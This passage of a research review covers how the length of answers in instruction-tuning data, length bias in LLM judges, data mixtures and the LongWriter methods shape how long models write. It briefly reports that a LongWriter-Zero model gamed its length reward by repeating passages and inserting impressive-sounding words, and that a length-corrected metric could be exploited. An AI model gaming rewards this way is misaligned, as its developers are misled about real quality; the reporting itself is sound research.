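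Selecting the longest answers probably also changes the task mix, because it favors requests that call for long answers, such as essays and itineraries, and leaves out most classification and short question answering. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the different tasks. Testing this would require long and short answers to the same requests, written equally well.

### How length-controlled win rates work

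Instead of changing the answers, one can estimate how much length affected the judge and subtract it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, do this with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a request $x$, they predict the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer $z_m$ to the baseline's answer $z_b$:

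$$q = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function, $1/(1 + e^{-u})$, turns any number $u$ into a probability. The sum inside it has three parts. The first, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the overall difference in quality between the two models. The second is the effect of length on the judge's choice, and the coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures its strength. Dividing by the standard deviation puts length differences on a common scale, and the tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further text. The third accounts for the difficulty of the request, $\gamma_x$, which may affect the two models differently.

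After fitting these numbers to the judge's actual decisions, the researchers set the length part to zero. For each request, this leaves the sum $u_x = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \gamma_x(\psi_m - \psi_b)$. The length-controlled win rate, in percent, is the average of the resulting probabilities over all $N$ requests:

$$W = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{x} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u_x}}$$

Suppose a model is somewhat worse than the baseline, with $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.5$, and its answer to a request of average difficulty ($\gamma_x = 0$) is one standard deviation longer. If $\phi_{m,b} = 1$, the length part adds $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, and the predicted probability of winning is logistic(0.26), or 56%. Without the length part it is logistic(−0.5), or 38%, so the model appears better than the baseline only because its answer is longer.

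Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking the same models for concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers served as the baseline, so they scored 50% by definition. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. Its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

The correction also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Alpaca-7B writes short answers, which had lowered its win rate. The correction raised that rate from 2.6% to 5.9%, so the model would still lose almost every comparison.

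### When the correction goes too far

The correction estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This can be misleading for a model that always writes too little. Dubois and colleagues found that someone could exploit the method by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and keeping only the best ones at full length. The regression then attributes the losses to length. This raised the win rate of a set of GPT-4 answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced the result to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

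*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found a similar problem with ordinary answers. It compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones for three styles of GPT-4 answers to the AlpacaEval requests:

| Style of answer | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
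| Written for quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate is closer to the human win rate in every row. People disliked the concise answers even more than GPT-4 did, so a preference for longer answers is not always an error by the judge. The study proposes comparing each answer with a reference of similar length instead. With such references, the concise answers won 29.6% of comparisons judged by people and 28.4% of those judged by GPT-4.

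This is consistent with the better match with Chatbot Arena, because a correction can rank models more accurately and still give a poor estimate of how people would judge one unusually short set of answers. For models trained on academic collections, the raw rate is more relevant than the corrected one to whether users get what they asked for, since an answer that stops too early should count as a failure. Judging whether these models can write well requires answers of similar length, and it is safer to have the model write longer answers than to estimate their quality with a regression.

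Newer judges may need less correction. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models as judges and found that most preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When one answer was a cut-off version of the other, all five chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. This case is the most similar to a model that stops too early, and preferring the longer answer is correct here.

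*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions. The highest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. The paper warns against applying this result to other tasks or grading instructions. The result also does not rule out length bias in the Tülu win rates, which came from a version of GPT-4 released in March 2023.

### The same kind of test on newer base models

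In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment. They trained more than 1,000 models from twelve base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Their ten datasets included three FLAN subsets of multiple-choice and short-answer questions. In the main comparison, they trained each model on 1,000 examples from one dataset and reported results for ten of the base models.

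Averaged over these base models, training on FLAN lowered scores on most of the 12 benchmarks. The exception was Natural Questions, a short-answer test whose training questions are part of one FLAN subset. Alpaca and UltraChat (generated conversations) improved scores on most benchmarks. Academic data looks worse here than in the Tülu study, where it raised scores on MMLU and TyDi QA. The FLAN subsets are narrower than FLAN V2, and newer base models may have less to gain from practice with exam questions.

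Average answer length was only modestly correlated with improvement. LIMA, with its long and carefully chosen answers, helped less than Alpaca. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the training text is under a base model, was a better predictor. Datasets with lower perplexity led to larger gains.

These findings weaken the case for length as a general measure of good training data, but they are weaker evidence about long-form writing. Only two of the 12 benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, use open-ended requests, so an average over all of them mostly reflects other skills. Perplexity may also partly reflect length, because a one-word label can be hard to predict, while many tokens in a long answer are easy to predict from the words before them.

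### Base models and fine-tuned models today

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) found that the fine-tuned versions of three models generally wrote longer outputs than the base versions, which suggests that instruction tuning no longer makes models too brief. The comparison used 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts on four tasks, with a limit of 4,000 tokens.

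One reason is that base models often continue a request instead of answering it, as GPT-3 did with the frog story. When given a student's problem and asked for a creative solution, Qwen3's base model wrote only one sentence, which was about attracting donors and ended in a colon.

The averages give a more mixed picture. The paper reports the total uncertainty in a model's choices over a whole output, $CE^*$, and a measure of uncertainty per token, GenPPL. The average length is $CE^* / \ln(\text{GenPPL})$, which gives these approximate values in tokens, with the base model first and the fine-tuned version second:

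| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 350 → 550 | 660 → 440 | 330 → 1,120 |
| Mathematics | 270 → 260 | 360 → 190 | 320 → 380 |
| Programming | 400 → 390 | 280 → 530 | 510 → 410 |
| Sentence completion | 530 → 220 | 510 → 220 | 500 → 890 |

The average rose clearly in only five of the 12 cases. The mathematics results partly agree with those of *How code helps different tasks?*, in which all 60 fine-tuned models gave shorter answers than their base models.

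Fine-tuning can make a typical output longer while lowering the average length, because base models sometimes fail to stop. On programming tasks, 4.3% of the Gemma base model's outputs reached the 4,000-token limit, while none of the fine-tuned version's did. The outputs that reached the limit account for about 170 tokens of the base model's 510-token average.

The length of a base model's output also depends heavily on the prompt. When Cheng and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, the base models often went on to generate more questions and answers, which made their outputs much longer. The fine-tuned models wrote much shorter stories than they had without the examples, because the example answers were short. A fine-tuned model that writes less than its base model may therefore have learned where the answer ends, rather than become too brief.

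Instruction data also does not fully explain why a current model writes more. Developers usually follow instruction tuning with preference training, and *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes earlier work in which reward models scored longer answers higher even when the extra text did not make the answers more helpful.

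## Mixing academic tasks with chat and code

Developers usually train on a mixture of collections, as Wang and Ivison's team did for Tülu. Short academic answers may harm long-form writing less in a mixture, because the model also learns from longer answers.

### Every combination of P3, code and chat

*Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) took 20,000 examples each from P3, Alpaca and CodeAlpaca and trained Llama-2 on every combination of the three. P3 consists mostly of five kinds of task, including classification and question answering. Alpaca's requests are much more varied, and their most common verbs are "generate", "create" and "describe".

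The table gives three scores for each model. "Benchmarks" is the average accuracy on six tests, including MMLU. "Code" is the percentage of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt. "Chat" is the average of GPT-4's ratings of eight qualities, such as completeness and readability, in answers to 1,180 requests, scaled to a maximum of 100.

| Training data | Benchmarks, 7B | Code, 7B | Chat, 7B | Benchmarks, 13B | Code, 13B | Chat, 13B |
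|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 13.7 | – | 58.8 | 15.4 | – |
| Alpaca | 56.9 | 13.5 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 15.1 | 64.0 |
| CodeAlpaca | 56.2 | 16.2 | 57.4 | 60.7 | 17.9 | 62.4 |
| P3 | 58.2 | 4.6 | 45.8 | 61.1 | 0.3 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca, CodeAlpaca | 56.1 | 17.5 | 61.2 | 59.5 | 17.1 | 65.6 |
| Alpaca, P3 | 56.9 | 13.8 | 58.2 | 61.0 | 8.3 | 61.0 |
| CodeAlpaca, P3 | 57.9 | 16.8 | 54.2 | 61.9 | 18.2 | 58.2 |
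| All three | 57.1 | 16.0 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 20.2 | 61.4 |

P3 alone produced by far the lowest chat ratings, and adding it to other data lowered the rating every time, by 1.6 to 4.2 points. But these losses are small compared with the gap of about 15 points between Alpaca alone and P3 alone. Models trained on both Alpaca and P3 kept more than 80% of Alpaca's advantage. When Köksal and colleagues added LongForm-C to FLAN, LLaMA-7B kept about 70% of LongForm-C's advantage in writing.

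P3's effect on the benchmarks depended on what else was in the mixture. Wang, Li and colleagues write that specialized data consistently improves scores in its own area, but adding P3 to Alpaca left the average unchanged at both model sizes. MMLU scores rose by 1.6 and 3.3 points, while scores for reading comprehension and for choosing the end of a story fell. When the mixture also included CodeAlpaca, adding P3 raised the average by 1.0 to 1.7 points.

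The code scores resemble those of BLOOMZ-P3, which also trained on no code. Adding P3 to Alpaca cut the 13B model's score from 15.1 to 8.3. With CodeAlpaca in the mixture, adding P3 did not consistently lower scores, and the 13B model scored highest with all three datasets.

At 7B, the model trained on P3 alone scored almost the same as the Alpaca model for logical correctness (47.2 against 47.6), but much lower for completeness (29.0 against 48.0) and insightfulness (30.4 against 50.4). Answers that stop too early would produce this pattern. However, factuality was also 15 points lower, so brevity may not be the only problem, and the researchers did not report answer lengths.

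### Adding short answers or replacing long ones

These mixtures added P3 examples to Alpaca's without replacing any, so the model trained on both saw 40,000 examples, including the same 20,000 from Alpaca. If the total were fixed at 20,000 examples, an equal mixture would contain only 10,000 from each. Alpaca would still make up half the mixture, but the model would see half as many of the longer answers.

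The drop in chat ratings therefore cannot come from a loss of Alpaca examples. Either P3 itself lowered the ratings, perhaps because its short answers make up half of the mixture's examples of where to end a response, or the extra training did some harm.

Wang, Li and colleagues did not include a model trained on 40,000 Alpaca examples in their table, so we cannot rule out an effect of extra training. They also varied the ratio of P3 and code to Alpaca, keeping Alpaca at 20,000 examples. Benchmark and code scores fell at first, then rose to a peak at a ratio of 1.5. But they did not rate chat in this test, so it does not show how much P3 a mixture can include before the model's chat answers get worse.

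### Five task types under a limited budget

Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, studied how many task types to combine. Many instruction collections have no task labels, and labelling them by hand is slow, so the researchers used a few seed instructions to extract examples of five types automatically: programming, mathematics problems, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. They compared 51 mixtures with different combinations and proportions.

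With small datasets, one or two task types worked best. With larger datasets, certain combinations of three worked best. Programming and mathematics helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other.

Displacement is a simple explanation for the effect of dataset size. If 1,000 examples cover five types equally, only 200 are stories. A set of 10,000 has 2,000 stories, which may be enough to learn from even though their share is the same. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, warn against concluding that the number of task types itself matters. The trend could also arise if the average benefit of adding a type changes with the budget.

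Displacement may also explain why programming examples interfered with creative writing here, while CodeAlpaca slightly improved the chat ratings of models trained on Alpaca. Wang, Li and colleagues added code without removing any Alpaca examples, but under a fixed budget, programming examples replace stories. The tests also differ, since most chat requests do not ask for creative writing.

A budget can limit tokens instead of examples. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) sorted examples from FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions by the length of the answer relative to the prompt, then divided each collection into three groups with equal numbers of tokens, counting both prompts and answers. They trained the base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on each group.

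Models trained on the examples with relatively long answers had the lowest perplexity on held-out data. A model judge also tended to score their answers towards the higher end, but the differences were too small to be certain. Someone limited to academic tasks can therefore improve the mix by favoring those with longer answers. Perplexity may exaggerate the benefit, because if every answer token counts equally, long answers dominate both training and testing. Each result also comes from a single training run.

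### The number of conversations and their share

In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) varied the number of conversations in a mixture separately from the amount of other data. They combined ShareGPT conversations with 110,142 solutions to school mathematics problems and 20,022 examples from CodeAlpaca. They tested chat with MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 scores answers out of 10.

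The table shows results for LLaMA-7B. The last column includes all the mathematics and code examples.

| Conversations | Share of the mixture | Chat score, conversations only | Chat score, with mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | 0.3% | 4.00 | 4.69 |
| 1,344 | 1.0% | 5.11 | 5.16 |
| 5,378 | 4.0% | 5.61 | 5.27 |
| 21,515 | 14.2% | 5.85 | 5.73 |
| 86,060 | 39.8% | 5.88 | 5.76 |

The score rises gradually as the share of conversations grows, then levels off. With 21,515 conversations, about a seventh of the mixture, the model did almost as well as with four times as many. Each conversation can contain several long replies, so their share of the answer tokens may be quite different.

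The other data helped when there were only 336 conversations, perhaps because any practice in answering requests was useful. It lowered the score by 0.34 points with 5,378 conversations, but by only 0.12 points with more than that.

Dong and colleagues then kept the number of conversations at 1,344 and varied the rest of the mixture. As they increased the mathematics and code examples from 508 to 130,164, the share of conversations fell from 73% to 1%, but the chat score stayed between 5.07 and 5.17. When they instead shrank all three datasets together, keeping conversations at about 40% of the mixture, the score fell by more than a point. In this experiment, the number of conversations mattered more than their share.

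Small differences in these scores mean little. The same mixture, with 1,344 conversations and all the other data, appears twice in the results, with scores of 5.16 and 5.09. The loss from mixing was clearer in the larger models, where adding all the mathematics and code lowered the chat score from 6.13 to 5.73 at 13 billion parameters and from 6.63 to 6.07 at 33 billion.

These results may not carry over to P3. Dong and colleagues suggest that mathematics hardly conflicts with chat because the two are very different. A model can easily recognize a mathematics problem and answer it in the appropriate style. Many P3 prompts are questions in ordinary language, so a model may have more trouble learning to give them short answers while giving similar questions from users longer ones. Mathematics solutions and programs also give a model more practice in continuing a response than one-word labels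 do.

### A thousand long answers with shorter ones

LIMA's long answers come closer to the writing that academic collections lack. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) mixed 1,000 LIMA examples with data whose answers are mostly shorter than a paragraph. They used two MosaicML base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B.

The smaller model's short-answer data came from Instruct-v1, which combines Dolly with replies from Anthropic's conversation data. The larger model's came from Instruct-v3, which adds many questions about long passages, as well as mathematics and database queries. Neither dataset consists mainly of labels, so both differ less from LIMA than P3 does.

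The benchmark score is an average over 34 tests, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of the same base model trained only on LIMA. This comparison used 300 open-ended requests from LIMA's test set.

| Base model | Training data | Benchmarks | Preferred to LIMA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | LIMA | 34.1 | – |
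| | 5,000 short-answer examples | 35.6 | 40.9% |
| | Both | 34.9 | 65.1% |
| | All 59,300 short-answer examples | 36.0 | 45.3% |
| MPT-30B | LIMA | 43.9 | – |
| | 1,000 short-answer examples | 46.6 | 20.5% |
| | Both | 45.2 | 46.7% |
| | All 56,200 short-answer examples | 46.1 | 39.3% |

Adding LIMA to the short-answer examples greatly improved the open-ended answers of both models. It also removed about half of the benchmark advantage that the short-answer examples had over LIMA, though the differences are small. For MPT-30B, most of the loss was in reading comprehension, where the score fell from 58.2 to 51.2.

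For MPT-7B, the mixture even beat LIMA alone on open-ended requests, although long answers made up only a sixth of its examples. LIMA's 1,000 examples may have been too few for the weaker base model, so it benefited from training on more examples of any kind. Long answers also made up more than a sixth of the training text. If the short answers averaged 91 tokens, as Dolly's do, LIMA's 443-token answers would account for about half of the answer tokens.

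For MPT-30B, long answers made up half of the examples, and the result of 46.7% is close to a tie. But when Jha and colleagues used requests from the Instruct-v3 test set, the model trained only on LIMA beat the one trained on the mixture 66.9% of the time. The short-answer examples therefore seem to have somewhat harmed the larger model, even on requests similar to those examples.

GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, which could affect all these comparisons. Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA models tended to write more and to use bullet points, but they did not measure answer length. They also trained each model only once.

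A sixth or a seventh of the examples was enough for good chat results in these two studies, but that doesn't generalize to long-form writing. In one experiment, long tasks made up 10% of BLOOMZ's data but barely lengthened its translations, probably because its loss gave every answer the same weight. Neither MT-Bench scores nor GPT-4's preferences show whether a model can write an essay of the requested length.

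### Training on chat last

Developers can also train on different types of data in separate stages. Dong and colleagues compared ordinary mixing with training on mathematics and code first and conversations afterwards. In a third version, they added 1/256 of the mathematics and code examples to the conversations in the second stage to help the model retain what it had learned.

| Training order | Mathematics, 7B | Chat, 7B | Mathematics, 33B | Chat, 33B |
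|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 47.5 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 6.07 |
| Mathematics and code, then chat | 32.6 | 6.02 | 44.2 | 6.43 |
| The same, with a few reminders | 41.9 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 6.73 |

When the models trained on conversations last, they improved at chat but lost much of their mathematical ability. Including only 508 examples from earlier training among the more than 86,000 in this last stage recovered most of the loss at 7B and nearly all of it at 33B, without lowering chat scores.

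As the share of mathematics and code in the second stage rose from 0.6% to 60%, LLaMA-7B's chat score fell gradually from 6.08 to 5.63. Training order had a much larger effect. In runs where the conversations did not come last, the chat score was between 3.68 and 4.70.

*MAP-Neo* (2024) used a similar order, training its language model first on a large set of instructions for basic skills, then on more than 100,000 conversations with real users. The second phase improved the model's scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval without reducing its basic skills. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) instead left examples written in prompt templates out of the chat training data, because they might limit what the model could do.

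## LongWriter and the longest answer in the training data

Chat data has longer answers than academic collections, but the length of its answers is also limited. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight chat models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. The outputs levelled off at about 2,000 words (or characters, for prompts in Chinese). As the requested length rose above 10,000 words, the outputs got shorter because the models refused more often.

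All eight models could accept at least 128,000 tokens of input, and pretraining includes long documents. Bai and colleagues therefore suspected that the instruction data, in which few answers exceed 2,000 words, was limiting the length of the models' output. Yet more than 1% of prompts in a public log of ChatGPT conversations explicitly ask for over 2,000 words.

### Removing the longest answers

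To test their suspicion, the researchers took 180,000 examples from the chat data of the GLM-4 models. They made three training sets from these examples, limiting answers to 500 words in the first, 1,000 in the second and 2,000 in the third. Then they trained a copy of the base model GLM-4-9B on each set and asked each copy for texts of 500 to 4,000 words.

| Longest answer allowed | Share of the data kept | Longest output |
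|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The length of the model's longest output closely follows the length of the longest training answer. This fits the way the loss works, since every answer in the first set ends by word 500 and the model is never trained to continue past that point.

The experiment isolates the effect of length better than the comparison of LongForm and FLAN does, because its three datasets come from one collection and differ only in what the filter removed.

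The 500-word filter removed about 50,000 examples, including most requests for essays, reports and stories. The first copy therefore had less data and a different task mix, as well as shorter answers. Comparing the other two copies avoids most of this problem. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 words adds back only about 3,400 examples, or 1.9% of the data, yet the longest output doubles. Such a small change in the amount of data can hardly explain the doubling.

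Even this comparison does not separate the effect of answer length from the effect of request type, because the 3,400 examples are probably mostly essays and reports. Training on the same requests with condensed answers would separate the two. The test was also small, with eight prompts at each of four lengths.

### Building 6,000 long answers

If long answers are what the data lacks, someone has to write them, and in 2024 no chat model could do so in one go. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o write them in pieces:

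1. Plan. Given the request, GPT-4o writes an outline with a main point and a word count for each section, between 200 and 1,000 words.
2. Write. GPT-4o writes the sections one at a time. Each time it sees the request, the outline and everything written so far.

Writing one section at a time, GPT-4o produced texts of up to about 20,000 words. When it wrote all the sections in parallel, without seeing the earlier ones, its coherence score from a model judge fell from 93.3 to 88.5 out of 100.

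The researchers collected 6,000 requests that call for more than 2,000 words, half from GLM-4's chat data and half from the ChatGPT log, and answered them with this method. The answers run from 2,000 to 32,000 words, though fewer than 100 reach 20,000. The researchers added these examples to the 180,000 general ones, so long answers made up 3% of the combined collection. They then trained two base models on it, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, to produce LongWriter-9B and LongWriter-8B.

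Unlike BLOOMZ's developers, Bai and colleagues weighted every token equally in the loss, after finding that weighting every answer equally worked less well for long outputs. This may be why a 3% share was enough here.

### A score for length

To measure whether a model writes as much as the user asked for, Bai and colleagues compare the requested length $l$ with the actual length $l'$:

$$S_l = \begin{cases} 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{l'/l - 1}{3}\right) & \text{if } l' > l \\[2ex] 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{l/l' - 1}{2}\right) & \text{if } l' \leq l \end{cases}$$

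Suppose a user asks for 10,000 words.

| Words written | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 − (5 − 1)/2 = −1, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 1 − (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 | 50 |
| 20,000 | 1 − (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67 | 67 |

Writing half the requested length lowers LongWriter's length score more than writing twice the requested length, because the researchers consider short answers the worse failure. The score reaches zero at a third of the requested length, so if the request is for 10,000 words, answers of 300 and 3,000 words both score zero.

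LongWriter's test, LongBench-Write, has 120 requests, each of which states a length. GPT-4o rates the quality of each answer and is told to ignore length. The table compares LongWriter-9B with the same base model trained only on the general data.

| Requested length | Length score, general data | Length score, with long answers | Quality, general data | Quality, with long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
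| Under 500 words | 83.8 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 25.7 | 76.0 | 71.9 | 80.2 |
| 4,000 to 20,000 | 0.0 | 80.3 | 71.9 | 77.3 |
| All requests | 48.1 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 82.3 |

In the longest group, the requested length averages 8,000 words. LongWriter-9B's answers averaged 7,528 words, compared with 1,156 for the ordinary chat version of GLM-4-9B. When the researchers asked for up to 30,000 words, the LongWriter models' longest outputs were between 10,000 and 20,000 words, roughly the range where their training data becomes sparse.

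Length scores for short requests hardly changed, so the model wrote more only when the request called for a longer answer.

The quality scores are harder to trust. GPT-4o wrote the 6,000 long answers and also graded the test, so it may favor a model that imitates it. Most of the gain was in the "breadth and depth" category, where a longer text has an advantage even if the judge doesn't reward length itself.

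### Long answers that did not help

In another version, Bai and colleagues replaced the 6,000 answers with 6,000 existing texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words, and had a model write the requests, as in LongForm. The longest training answer was many times longer than in the general data, but the trained model wrote no more than before, and its length score for the longest requests stayed at zero. Adding long answers to the training data therefore does not always raise the limit on how much a model writes.

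The researchers blame messy web text and requests unlike those of real users. Two later papers suggest the problem may also arise when a request doesn't indicate how long its answer should be.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, inspected LongWriter's 6,000 examples and found that 70.9% of the requests state no length. Others state a length that the answer doesn't match, such as a request for a 50,000-word romance with an answer of 16,199 words. Chen and colleagues kept only the 666 examples that state a length and have a length score of at least 80, then fine-tuned the chat model Qwen2-7B-Instruct on several mixtures.

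| Training data | Passes | Length score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.9 | 85.9 |
| 6,000 long, 6,000 general | 2 | 52.8 | 80.0 |
| 6,000 long, 180,000 general | 1 | 64.6 | 79.4 |
| 666 long | 4 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| 666 long, 13,320 general | 2 | 75.6 | 83.4 |

The model followed length requests better after Chen and colleagues removed 89% of the long examples. It seems to need examples in which the requested length determines the length of the answer, and examples where the two don't match may do harm. The runs also differ in the number of passes and the amount of general data, so filtering may not explain all of the improvement. Chen and colleagues filtered the data with the same formula that scores the test, where every request states a length, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a request for "a detailed report".

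The same recipe gave GLM-4-9B's chat version a length score of 77.4, close to LongWriter-9B's 78.6, with less than 4% as many training examples, counting repeats. The chat version needed fewer examples largely because it had already learned to follow instructions, while LongWriter-9B had to learn this from the general data.

In *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024) retried the method that had failed for Bai and colleagues, using 6,000 human-written texts and adding length requirements to the generated requests. On their own test, with requests for 2,000 to 8,000 words, this raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's length score from 3.4 to 58.3. Answers that GPT-4o had written section by section raised it to 58.5, so existing texts can work as well as synthetic ones. But the human-written texts worked badly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its length score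 reached only 18.5, its quality score fell from 79.4 to 43.0, and its answers contained a lot of repetition.

### Answers that a model lengthens for itself

Bai and colleagues argue that training on data written by existing models cannot raise the limit on output length, since those models have the same limit. Their method avoids this problem by joining short pieces into long texts. Quan and colleagues found a way to raise the limit without a stronger model or long texts from outside.

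They start with two copies of one chat model, a generator that answers requests and an extender that lengthens answers:

1. The generator answers a request, at first with about 1,000 words.
2. The extender expands the first half of the answer until it is about as long as the whole answer was.
3. The researchers cut the last third of this expansion, so that it does not come to a premature close. The extender then continues from there and expands the rest in the same way.
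4. Filters discard answers that repeat themselves, stop mid-sentence or have hardly grown.
5. The generator trains on the lengthened answers as replies to the original requests, and the extender trains to turn the short versions into the long ones.

After three rounds, the average output had grown to about 8,000 words. The researchers then added length requirements to the requests and trained the original chat model on the accumulated answers. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's length score rose from 3.4 to 60.5, slightly more than when it was trained on GPT-4o's answers, and its quality score rose from 81.7 to 85.8. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 72.9 to 72.5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length score rose from 2.4 to 51.6, but its MMLU accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

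This contradicts the claim that models cannot supply the data, but is consistent with the link between training answers and output length, because the model still trained on longer answers in each round. The model could already produce the sentences in the long answers, since it wrote them itself, but it had not learned to produce them as one continuous answer.

### Rewarding length instead of demonstrating it

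Reinforcement learning removes the long demonstrations altogether. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B without showing it any long answers to imitate. For each request the model writes several answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each answer gets three scores:

- Length. Another model first estimates a suitable range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. An answer within the range earns 1, and a shorter one earns its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words would earn 0.5. Answers above the range lose points gradually.
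- Writing quality. A reward model trained on human preferences grades the answer.
- Format. This score checks the structure of the output and penalizes repetition.

The researchers put the three scores on a common scale before averaging them, so that the model could not succeed through length alone. They also had the model write a plan before its answer.

All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-32B. WritingBench has 1,200 writing requests, and a model judge grades each answer out of 10. Arena-Write has 100 requests, and its Elo rating summarizes how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of six other models.

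| Training | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on LongWriter's long answers and chat data | 8.08 | 964 |
| Reinforcement learning, no plan | 8.04 | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning with a plan | 8.12 | 1221 |
| The same, after extra pretraining on long texts | 8.69 | 1447 |

The table only partly supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning clearly beats fine-tuning. Without a plan, reinforcement learning did much worse than fine-tuning on Arena-Write. With a plan, it did much better than fine-tuning on Arena-Write but was almost level on WritingBench. The fine-tuned model did not write a plan, so some of the difference may come from planning. Planning probably does not explain all of it, because Bai and colleagues found that adding outlines to LongWriter's training answers barely changed either score.

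The final model, LongWriter-Zero, also learned from long texts. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it on 30 billion tokens, mostly from novels and other books. The model learned to continue these texts rather than to answer requests, but they probably helped it write at length. However, the same pretraining raised the fine-tuned model's Arena-Write rating by only 7 points.

The third row is the best test of the claim that the length of training answers limits the length of output. That model learned to write long answers without long demonstrations or extra books, so people do not have to put long answers into the data. The model still trains on long answers, though, because it writes them itself during training, up to a limit of 14,000 tokens.

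When they trained with rewards, Wu and colleagues saw the model reach the target length by repeating passages with small changes, and insert impressive-sounding words that the reward model scored highly. Better reward models would help, but *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that current ones do considerably worse on long texts than their overall scores suggest.

### Longer output without training

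Early stopping seems to be more than a habit, since forcing an unchanged model to write longer gives poor text. Preventing BLOOMZ from stopping produced poor translations, and Quan and colleagues saw a similar problem in newer models. When they tried minimum lengths and other generation settings, human ratings of the text fell sharply beyond 2,000 words.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, got better results by giving the model something to write next. Their software blocks the end-of-sequence token and closing phrases such as "I hope these" until the last section. Once a section reaches its target length, the software waits for the end of a sentence, then makes the model much more likely to write the next section's title.

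They tested this on stories with 100 sections and a total target of about 20,000 words, running each request five times.

| Model | Average length | Standard deviation | Story quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 words | 76 | 86.7 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 words | 2,866 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the software | 15,651 words | about 2,200 | 86.7 |

The same model, with no further training, wrote 35 times as much, and the judge rated the longer output no lower. This is stronger evidence than the BLOOMZ experiment that a model's usual output can be shorter than what it is able to write. The method depends on a structure the user specifies in advance, and a set of 100 short episodes is easier to extend than a continuous argument. But He and colleagues also adapted it to ordinary writing requests, using the target length instead of section titles, and scored 85.3 on LongBench-Write,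 compared with 80.5 for LongWriter-9B.

The table also shows limits to LongWriter's success. Five runs of the same request varied widely in length, and many runs ended early or fell into repetition. A model can average 7,500 words on requests for 8,000 and still be unreliable when the target is much higher.

### Losing count

Training answers may not be the only reason outputs miss their target lengths. To stop at 5,000 words, a model also has to estimate how much it has written.

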